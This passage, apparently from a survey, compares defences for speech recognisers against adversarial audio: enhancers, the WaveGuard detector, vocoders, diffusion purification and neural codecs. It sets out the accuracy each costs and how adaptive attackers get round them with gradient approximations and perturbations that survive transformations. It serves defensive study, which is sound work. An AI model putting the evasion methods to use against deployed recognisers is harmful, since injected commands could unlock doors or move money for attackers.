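Masking did better than mapping in every comparison. When the enhancer passed features to the recogniser, masking reduced errors even on the quiet booth recordings, while mapping raised the error rate on them by about half a point. But an enhancer that has to work with any recogniser must output a waveform, and with waveform output, masking also raised the error rate on the booth recordings, by about a quarter of a point.

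Du and colleagues ran the same enhancers with an older kind of recogniser, based on Gaussian mixtures instead of a neural network. Mapping log-mel features cut that recogniser's WER on noisy speech from 31.70 to 23.48 per cent. So mapping harmed the neural recogniser partly because that recogniser needed so little enhancement.

Shi, whose comparison on noisy Mandarin favoured mapping when the recogniser had learned only from clean speech, also combined the two. A small network estimates, for each time-frequency bin, whether the mapping or the masking result is closer to the clean speech. It then adds the two results, weighted by these estimates:

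Ŝ = A ⊙ Ŝ_map + B ⊙ Ŝ_mask

where A and B hold the weights. The fused output had the best quality scores, with PESQ rising from 1.50 for the noisy speech to 2.07. But the share of wrong characters, 21.8 per cent without any enhancement, rose to 41.5 per cent with fusion, slightly worse than with mapping alone. Even in the mildest noise, 20 dB below the speech, mapping, masking and fusion all added errors.

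When Shi trained the enhancers and the recogniser together to reduce recognition errors, fusion did best, with 17.3 per cent of characters wrong, one percentage point lower than masking alone. But the fused audio had become a set of features for that particular recogniser, and its PESQ was only 1.08, lower than that of the untreated noisy speech. Neither Shi nor Du and colleagues tested their systems against attacks, and they ranked mapping and masking in opposite orders for an unmodified neural recogniser, so there is no general reason to expect either method to harm recognition less.

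### Recognisers that already cope with noise

Enhancement is less useful to a recogniser trained on very large and varied collections of speech. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested four such recognisers on 500 mock medical consultations in Indian English. The recognisers were Whisper, Nvidia's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Parrotlet-a, which was trained for Indian healthcare. The researchers enhanced the speech with MetricGAN+, a masking network that predicts gains for the magnitudes and keeps the phase of the input. It learns to maximise a quality score instead of matching the clean signal.

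Chondhekar and colleagues tested the original recordings and nine noisy versions of each. Enhancement made the transcripts worse in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. On the originals, it raised the WER by between 1.32 and 3.19 percentage points, with a mean of 2.06. With background noise 50 dB below the speech, which is practically inaudible, enhancement raised Whisper's WER from 6.54 to 9.82 per cent. The table shows the WERs in per cent for two of the harsher conditions. Different spellings of the same number or unit are counted as correct.

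| Recogniser | Hospital noise at 10 dB | The same, enhanced | Loudest white noise | The same, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82 | 25.83 | 16.19 | 51.11 |
| Parakeet | 10.86 | 16.79 | 15.58 | 27.48 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34 | 12.32 | 11.20 | 57.77 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22 | 9.24 | 7.69 | 22.46 |

Enhancement did the most damage under white noise, the condition that most resembles a simple adversarial perturbation. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that the recognisers had already learned to handle noise and that the enhancer removed useful detail or added artefacts, but they did not separate these explanations. They tried only one enhancer, MetricGAN+, and caution that others might behave differently. MetricGAN+ uses a mask, so it can pass good audio through unchanged, but this did not protect the original recordings. It was trained to raise a quality score, and that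 objective did not require it to leave good speech unchanged.

Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found similar harm with a much newer kind of model. Meta's SAM-Audio extracts the sound described in a text prompt by generating a new waveform. They used its smallest version to extract the speech from 824 noisy English recordings and 929 Bengali clips from YouTube, then transcribed the results with five sizes of Whisper. On the English recordings, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the audio with a clean reference, improved from 32.28 to 35.99 dB. But the WER rose in all ten combinations of language and model size.

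Six of those ten combinations provide little evidence, because Whisper's WER was above 100 per cent before any processing. On the English recordings, even large-v3, normally one of the best versions, had a WER of 119 per cent, which suggests a fault in the set-up. In the other four, the English WER rose from 10.53 to 21.66 per cent for the base model, from 16.12 to 26.63 for tiny and from 18.65 to 27.43 for medium, and the Bengali WER rose from 65.83 to 77.35 for large-v3. Islam and colleagues did not test clean speech, so their figures show only that better signal quality can accompany worse transcripts.

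Other recent results are more mixed. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, Demucs and DeepFilterNet3 both made Whisper worse on speech with random noise but improved VibeVoice-ASR. Because an enhancer that does little harm to one recogniser may do more to another, an operator has to test the actual recogniser and enhancer together, including on speech with no noise.

### How often must attacks occur for the defence to pay?

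Suppose the enhancer raises the benign WER by c points and lowers the ground-truth WER under attack by G points. If a share p of recordings carries an attack, the average WER falls when p · G exceeds (1 − p) · c, which means

p > c / (c + G)

In the trial by Joshi and colleagues, the jointly tuned enhancer with the frozen recogniser raised the benign WER from 4.53 to 5.70 per cent, an increase (c) of 1.17 points. Under PGD-500 at ε = 0.01, it lowered the WER from 97.81 to 25.40 per cent, a reduction (G) of 72.41 points. The break-even share of attacked recordings, c/(c + G), is 1.17/73.58, or about 1.6 per cent. If fewer than about one recording in 63 carries such an attack, the defence increases the average number of errors.

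The break-even share depends heavily on the attack's strength. For the PGD-7 rows below, c is 1.11 because the benign WER in those tests was 5.64 per cent.

| Attack | WER without defence (%) | WER with the jointly tuned enhancer (%) | Break-even share of attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, ε = 0.0001 | 6.44 | 6.24 | 85% |
| PGD-7, ε = 0.001 | 25.89 | 6.39 | 5.4% |
| PGD-7, ε = 0.01 | 63.63 | 10.29 | 2.0% |
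| PGD-500, ε = 0.01 | 97.81 | 25.40 | 1.6% |
| PGD-500, ε = 0.1 | 100.59 | 82.84 | 6.2% |

The defence becomes worthwhile soonest against attacks that do severe damage without it but are small enough for the enhancer to handle. Very faint attacks do too little damage to justify using it, and very loud ones defeat it.

These percentages are rough, because c comes from only 100 recordings. If they contain about 2,000 words, an increase of 1.17 points is about 23 extra word errors. Part of the increase comes from the random noise that Joshi and colleagues added to every defended system, which raised the benign WER to 4.78 per cent by itself. The enhancer trained on stored attacks had a benign WER of 4.95 per cent in one set of tests and 4.63 in the other, presumably because the random noise was different. If the true value of c were between 0.5 and 2 points, the break-even share for PGD-500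 at ε = 0.01 would be between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent.

### One obeyed command

An attack rate of 1.6 per cent would be extraordinarily high for most services, so the defence would rarely be worthwhile if judged only by average error. But average error counts every wrong word equally. A mistake in a film subtitle is a nuisance, whereas a few wrong words can do serious harm if they make a voice assistant unlock a door or transfer money.

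At about 20 words per recording, the jointly tuned enhancer adds roughly one wrong word to every four ordinary recordings. If one recording in 100,000 carries a false command, the operator accepts about 23,000 extra wrong words for each command the enhancer blocks. That may be acceptable for a bank that asks customers to confirm anything unclear, but not for a captioning service. In medical dictation, the extra errors could be dangerous, for instance by changing a dose.

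Judging by the target WER, the jointly tuned enhancer is good at blocking commands. But Joshi and colleagues do not report how often the recogniser transcribed the attacker's complete phrase, which an operator would need to know for this calculation.

### Enhancing only suspicious recordings

An operator could avoid most of the cost by running the enhancer only when a detector raises an alarm. WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues built, rests on the observation that adversarial transcripts are fragile. It changes the audio slightly with a transformation h, transcribes both versions and raises an alarm if

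CER(f(x), f(h(x))) > t

where CER is the character error rate between the two transcripts and t is a threshold. A small change to ordinary speech hardly alters the transcript, but it often destroys the attacker's phrase.

Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations on 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences. The simple ones included rounding the samples and filtering out very low and high frequencies. Two rebuilt the speech from a compact description. One of these reduced the speech to a mel spectrogram, discarded the phase and estimated a new waveform. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), modelled the vocal tract as a filter and fed it artificial noise. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, its accuracy was between 83 and 100 per cent. Accuracy was lowest for an untargeted attack that adds the same perturbation to every recording.

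With such a detector, ordinary speech is enhanced only after a false alarm. If the detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary recordings and 95 per cent of attacked ones, the average loss c drops from 1.17 to 0.06 points and the break-even share from 1.6 to about 0.09 per cent. Hussain and colleagues point out that ordinary commands vastly outnumber attacks, so the false-alarm rate has to be extremely low. They reached high detection rates with no false alarms, but they tested only about 100 ordinary recordings, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

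Using the enhancer itself as h would require no extra computation, but the detector would then flag exactly those ordinary recordings whose transcripts the enhancer changes most. Switching to the enhanced version would therefore output the transcripts that enhancement damages most.

The recogniser must also work well without the enhancer. A recogniser that Ochiai and colleagues trained only on enhanced speech had a WER of 12.9 per cent on enhanced recordings but 30.5 per cent on the same recordings without enhancement, about twice that of a recogniser trained on noisy speech. Joint fine-tuning with the recogniser frozen avoids this problem.

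An attacker who knows about WaveGuard looks for a perturbation that survives the transformation, so that both transcripts agree. Hussain and colleagues added the recogniser's loss on the transformed audio to the usual attack objective and ran the attack for 5,000 steps. Where the transformation had no useful derivative, they used an approximation in the backward pass. In the table, an accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The last column compares the peak amplitude of the perturbation with that of the speech. In an attack on the undefended recogniser, the perturbation's peak was 45.3 dB below the speech's.

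| Transformation | Accuracy, attacker unaware (%) | Accuracy, attacker adapts (%) | Adaptive perturbation below the speech (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5 | 50 | 44.1 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Lower sampling rate and back | 100 | 50 | 32.7 |
| LPC | 100 | 86 | 29.4 |
| LPC, louder perturbation allowed | | 50 | 16.7 |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100 | 95.5 | 29.4 |
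| Mel spectrogram and back, louder perturbation allowed | | 50 | 15.1 |

The simple transformations gave almost no protection. Evading the filter required a perturbation only about 1 dB louder than an attack on a recogniser with no detector. Rebuilding the speech from a mel spectrogram or LPC forced the attacker to use a perturbation around 30 dB louder, which people would notice. A stronger attack might succeed with a quieter perturbation, because even at the higher limit only 31 per cent of the mel attacks produced the exact phrase from the transformed audio.

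If the enhancer runs only after an alarm, an adaptive attacker can either fool the detector and reach the undefended recogniser, or trigger the alarm and use a perturbation that survives enhancement. The attacker can choose whichever route allows the fainter perturbation, so the combined system is only as robust as the weaker route. With the filter as detector, an operator would avoid nearly all of the enhancer's drawbacks on clean speech but lose nearly all of its protection against an informed attacker.

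## Do methods that regenerate the speech or add randomness do better?

Vocoders, diffusion models and neural codecs discard part of the incoming audio and generate new speech from the rest, and several also add random noise. They work well against attackers who do not know about them. Against an attacker who did know, a vocoder in front of DeepSpeech kept the attacker's phrase out of the transcript but lost nearly all of the speaker's words. Diffusion models and codecs have better reported results, but some of the attacks used to test them were probably too weak.

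### Rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram

A vocoder is a network that turns a compact description of speech into a waveform. Żelasko and colleagues converted each incoming recording to a log-mel spectrogram, which discards phase and fine frequency detail. They then used Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder they had trained on 100,000 LibriSpeech utterances, to generate a new waveform from the spectrogram for the recogniser to transcribe.

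Like a mapping model, a vocoder outputs the waveform directly, but it works from a mel spectrogram instead of the input samples, so it cannot copy a perturbation sample by sample. It still receives any change the attack makes to the mel spectrogram. Because most recognisers use log-mel features, a perfect vocoder would return the attacked features to them almost unchanged. The protection presumably comes from the detail the spectrogram leaves out and from the vocoder's errors, which may make an unusual spectrogram more like that of ordinary speech.

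The table gives WERs in per cent. The targeted attack is Qin and colleagues' two-stage inaudible attack. Espresso is a more accurate recogniser than DeepSpeech. "Noise-trained" means that the recogniser's training data included random noise.

| System | Attack computed through | Benign | PGD-7, ε = 0.01: ground-truth | Targeted: ground-truth | Targeted: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | recogniser | 10.9 | 97.5 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
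| DeepSpeech, vocoder | recogniser | 14.1 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
| Noise-trained DeepSpeech, vocoder | recogniser | 17.0 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
| Noise-trained DeepSpeech, vocoder | vocoder and recogniser | 17.5 | 76.7 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Espresso | recogniser | 4.4 | 22.6 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Noise-trained Espresso, vocoder | recogniser | 5.2 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the vocoder more than halved DeepSpeech's ground-truth WER under attack but added 3.2 points to its benign WER. Żelasko and colleagues suspected that DeepSpeech coped badly with the vocoder's distortions. When they retrained DeepSpeech on resynthesised speech with added noise, its benign WER with the vocoder was 11.3 per cent, close to the original 10.9. Only operators who can retrain the recogniser can use this remedy.

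The informed attacker undid most of this. Under the joint targeted attack, the ground-truth WER was 97.6 per cent, so the transcripts contained almost nothing the speaker said. They had almost as little in common with the attacker's phrase, with a target WER of 93.0 per cent, so a voice assistant would not have received the false command.

A longer attack might also have produced the phrase. The targeted attack on DeepSpeech ran for at most 100 steps in its first stage and 25 in its second. Even against an undefended recogniser, Joshi and colleagues came much closer to the target phrase with 500 steps of PGD than with 7. Żelasko and colleagues did not attack Espresso and the vocoder jointly because doing so required too much computation, so there is no adaptive test of their best system.

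### Noise in the mel spectrogram

Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, added random noise between the two halves of this process. Their method, mel-domain noise flooding, gives the vocoder

S'(τ, m) = S(τ, m) + n(τ, m)

where S is the mel spectrogram and n is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise is stronger in the bands where 100 sample attacks had put most of their energy, which were mainly low frequencies. They also fine-tuned DeepSpeech on a mixture of resynthesised and original speech, with noise added to all of it.

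Most of their tests used MelGAN, a vocoder that takes no random input itself. The table gives WERs in per cent, measured against the ground-truth transcripts of 500 LibriSpeech utterances, after attacks of up to 100 steps.

| Defence | Benign | Untargeted PGD, ε = 0.01 | Untargeted PGD, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.5 | Targeted PGD, 20 dB | Targeted PGD, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 115.4 | 87.9 | 102.5 | 91.4 |
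| Randomised smoothing | 15.7 | 93.3 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 24.9 |
| MelGAN | 14.8 | 104.0 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| MelGAN with noise flooding | 16.0 | 65.6 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 29.2 |

MelGAN alone did little, so the noise provided most of the protection. Noise flooding beat randomised smoothing only against the louder perturbations, and smoothing did slightly better at 30 dB, where a listener would hardly notice the attack. Mehlman and colleagues mention fine-tuning the recogniser only for the vocoder systems. If they didn't also fine-tune it for smoothing, smoothing was at a disadvantage.

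An attacker who averaged the gradient over five runs raised the WER from 52.4 to 63.3 per cent in the ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.5 test. Averaging five runs still leaves 45 per cent of the random part of the gradient, so more runs would probably have raised the WER further. At ε = 0.01, noise of equal strength in every band gave a WER of 25.8 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for the shaped noise. The shape came from attacks limited in total size, and it evidently did not suit attacks like this one, which are limited sample by sample.

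With Parallel WaveGAN in place of MelGAN, the WER at ε = 0.01 was 41.7 per cent without noise flooding and 41.0 per cent with it. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that the extra noise made no difference because this vocoder already takes random noise as an input. The result is hard to reconcile with the 76.7 per cent that Żelasko and colleagues measured for the same kind of vocoder after only seven steps. Fine-tuning on resynthesised speech may explain part of the gap. The vocoder's randomness may also have made the attacker's gradient unreliable. The trial with averaging does not rule this out, because it covered only the MelGAN version.

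### Adding noise and taking it away again

Diffusion purification starts by adding noise to the whole recording:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x' + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

Here x' is the attacked waveform, z is Gaussian noise, and ᾱₙ is a number just below 1 that shrinks as the number of steps n grows. A network trained to generate clean speech then estimates the noise and removes it in n steps, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. The network can be trained without attack examples, and the recogniser stays unchanged.

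In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built such a defence, AudioPure, from DiffWave, a public diffusion model for waveforms. With DiffWave's settings, one step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.010, and three steps add noise with a standard deviation of 0.024 in total. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the noise is 14 dB below the speech after one step and only 6 dB below it after three.

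This process hides the perturbation but hardly shrinks it. In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) show that after the noise step the attacked and clean recordings differ by √ᾱₙ · ‖δ‖, and they use this to explain why diffusion removes perturbations. Their system works on spectrograms and can use hundreds of steps, which shrink the perturbation substantially. For three steps of AudioPure, however, √ᾱₙ is 0.9997, so the perturbation shrinks by only about 0.03%.

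The noise does not completely hide the perturbation either. At ε = 0.002, a perturbation spread over one second of audio can have a length ‖δ‖₂ of 0.253. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.024 in the direction of the perturbation, about a tenth of that length. A network sensitive to exactly that direction would still respond strongly to the perturbation, so the defence depends on the denoiser and recogniser being less sensitive to it.

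Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on single spoken digits, against an attacker who computed gradients through the purifier. The table gives the percentage of digits recognised under PGD-10.

| Steps | Noise level | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.008 | ε = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 94 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 90 | 70 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 89 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 84 | 84 | 69 |
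| 10 | 0.074 | 67 | 68 | 63 |

Hiding a larger perturbation takes more steps, but each step also obscures some of the speech. Against the smallest perturbation, one step was enough, and every further step lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues chose three steps as their standard setting.

They also ran the same test on Conv-TasNet, the masking network that Joshi and colleagues used, which provided the most direct comparison between masking and diffusion. They trained one version on stored attacks and put the other through joint adversarial fine-tuning with the digit classifier frozen. The results are percentages of digits recognised at ε = 0.002.

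| Defence | No attack | PGD-10 | PGD-70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| Conv-TasNet, stored attacks | 98 | 13 | 1 |
| Conv-TasNet, joint fine-tuning | 90 | 52 | 41 |
| Classifier retrained on attacks | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| AudioPure, three steps | 97 | 89 | 84 |

The two Conv-TasNet rows repeat the pattern found on full sentences. AudioPure did twice as well as the better of the two and also damaged ordinary speech less. But the joint fine-tuning lasted only 1,000 updates, and the attacker may have found Conv-TasNet much easier to attack because its gradient is exact and repeatable.

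For AudioPure, Wu and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate steps backwards instead of storing them. The reconstruction can be inaccurate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested the adjoint method on an image purifier. Accuracy under attack was 74.4 per cent with adjoint gradients and 46.8 per cent with gradients computed directly through a shortened version of the denoising process. *DiffAttack* (2023) found a similar drop, from 70.6 to 46.9 per cent, with a different attack.

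We cannot tell from these image results how far AudioPure's 84 per cent would fall. Checking would not take much computation, because three denoising steps are few enough to differentiate directly. Wu and colleagues averaged gradients over the random noise, which made little difference, but averaging does not correct an error that is the same in every run.

They also calculated a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. With much stronger noise, the system provably gave the right answer on 40 per cent of the digits for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ up to 0.25, roughly the size of the attacks above. It got at most 45 per cent right with no perturbation. Smoothing a classifier trained on noise, without a diffusion model, gave the same guarantee for 39 per cent of the digits.

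### From digits to sentences

Full sentences are a harder test because transcribing them requires far more detail than choosing between ten digits. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) put DiffWave in front of DeepSpeech and attacked 900 Common Voice sentences with Carlini and Wagner's method. The attack did not take DiffWave into account. The figures are for the longest sentences, which last six to seven seconds.

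| Steps | Characters correct, no attack (%) | Characters correct, attacked (%) | Attacker's exact phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1 | 24.7 | 94.3 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 0 |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two steps defend completely, and two steps did always stop the recogniser from outputting the attacker's exact phrase. But the recogniser still got 60 per cent of the characters wrong on attacked speech, and its character error rate on ordinary speech rose from 14 to 35 per cent. After five steps, the perturbation made almost no difference, but the recogniser failed on both ordinary and attacked speech.

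Part of the loss probably comes from using a diffusion model that wasn't trained on sentences. Kühne and colleagues used DiffWave's public checkpoint, which was trained on recordings of single digits. They also used the purifier as a detector, in the same way as WaveGuard, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of ordinary recordings.

DeepSpeech's low tolerance for noise is likely to be another cause. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports that one step of AudioPure lowered Whisper's WER on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings from 3.9 to 3.2 per cent. The small improvement may be chance, but the noise evidently did Whisper no harm on clean audiobook speech. On attacked recordings from YouTube, the same step increased the difference between Whisper's output and its transcripts of the originals from 4.7 to 8.6 per cent, although those attacks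 were aimed at a different system.

### Does the denoiser do anything?

That different system was a speaker verifier, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. This task is easier to defend than transcription, because the verifier makes only one judgement per recording and can tolerate losing a good deal of detail. The researchers removed AudioPure's denoiser and kept only its noise. With one step and an attacker who ignored the defence, the verifier's equal error rate was 3.85 per cent with the denoiser and 4.05 per cent without it. When they removed the noise as well, the rate was 69.35 per cent, the same as with no defence.

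Their alternative trains a small network to predict part of the noise for each recording and draws the rest at random. Training raises the verifier's similarity score between the original speech and the noisy versions of both the clean and attacked recordings. The table gives equal error rates in per cent under a 50-step MI-FGSM attack, with the perturbation about 30 dB or more below the speech. The last column is processing time divided by the recording's length.

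| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware | Attacker adapts | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | | |
| Random noise, level 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 0.006 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 0.050 |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, one diffusion step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, two diffusion steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 0.014 |

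Learned noise with two diffusion steps had the lowest error rate under adaptive attack, though only one point lower than AudioPure's. It also ran more than three times as fast as AudioPure and did less harm to unattacked speech.

It is more puzzling that the adaptive attack succeeded four times as often against plain noise as against AudioPure. Both add noise of the same strength, and their outputs are almost equally far from the original, with an SI-SDR (a measure of that distance) of 12.42 dB for plain noise and 12.49 dB for AudioPure. AudioPure's denoiser therefore reduces the error's energy by only about 2 per cent.

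The denoiser may help, because small differences in a waveform can matter to a neural network, but it seems more likely that calculating a gradient through it weakened the attack. Testing AudioPure on the files that defeated plain noise would help to check this. If they worked there too, the 10.40 per cent would reflect the attack's failure to find perturbations that work. Makarov and colleagues' diffusion enhancer raised the same suspicion.

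### Codecs and the choice of attack

A neural codec compresses audio by replacing exact values with entries from fixed tables. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers z, and a residual vector quantiser approximates z in stages:

r₀ = z, qᵢ = the entry of table i closest to rᵢ₋₁, rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ

Each table encodes the error left by the earlier ones. The decoder rebuilds the waveform from the sum q₁ + … + q_N, where N, the number of tables, is the quantiser's depth. A codec with few tables discards the perturbation along with much of the speech, while one with many tables reproduces both.

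The 2026 codec study measured this trade-off for three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, placed in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. When the attacker ignored the codec, WERs were lowest at middle depths, where the codec removed much of the perturbation but kept most of the speech. The neural codecs also beat the older Opus format at the same bitrate.

The researchers then attacked the codec and recogniser together. Choosing the closest entry in the codec's table has no useful derivative, so their first adaptive attack used the identity function as a stand-in for the codec and averaged gradients. The table gives Whisper's WER in per cent under this attack.

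| Codec | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 107.5 |
| Opus | 21.9 | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| EnCodec, 6 tables | 7.1 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| DAC, 6 tables | 7.0 | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| Mimi, 32 tables | 7.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 |

The adaptive attack barely worked, so these results are weak evidence of robustness, even though at face value they are the best for any defence of a sentence recogniser and required no training on attacks. The attack made little progress on its own objective even when ε was large, and codecs looked more robust under it than under the attack that ignored them. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so the codec result points to a fault in the adaptive one.

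A second adaptive attack replaced the hard choice of table entry with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. At ε = 0.005 it raised WERs substantially at low and middle depths, and the advantage that middle depths had shown in the first tests largely disappeared. In most cases the WER stayed level or fell as the number of tables grew, although DAC with Whisper was an exception.

An attacker can also avoid the quantiser's gradient by computing perturbations in the codec's internal representation, which the codec is built to preserve. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) takes this approach and concludes that attackers can exploit lossy compression.

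### Which results can be compared?

Comparisons within one trial are the safest, and only the digit test by Wu and colleagues uses the same adaptive attack on a masking enhancer and a regenerating method. Diffusion, the regenerating method, did much better, but the doubts about the gradient apply to this result, and the test covers only ten words.

Żelasko and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues tested sentences in similar enough set-ups for a rough comparison, using PGD-7 attacks computed through the whole system at ε = 0.01. The vocoder undid about 24 per cent of the damage to DeepSpeech, measured against the undefended recogniser. The masking enhancer undid 39 per cent when trained on stored attacks and 90 per cent after joint fine-tuning. The studies used different recognisers, and DeepSpeech was the more fragile. The vocoder had never been trained on attacks, so its result is more fairly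 compared with the 39 per cent.

The codec results do not belong in that comparison. DAC's 8.7 per cent at ε = 0.01 comes from an attack that its own developers found too weak, so it does not show that DAC is better than the jointly tuned mask, which had 25.4 per cent under PGD-500. The speaker verification figures cannot be converted into word error rates. No trial has yet tested a jointly tuned enhancer, a diffusion model and a codec with the same current recogniser, attacking each with the best gradient available for it.
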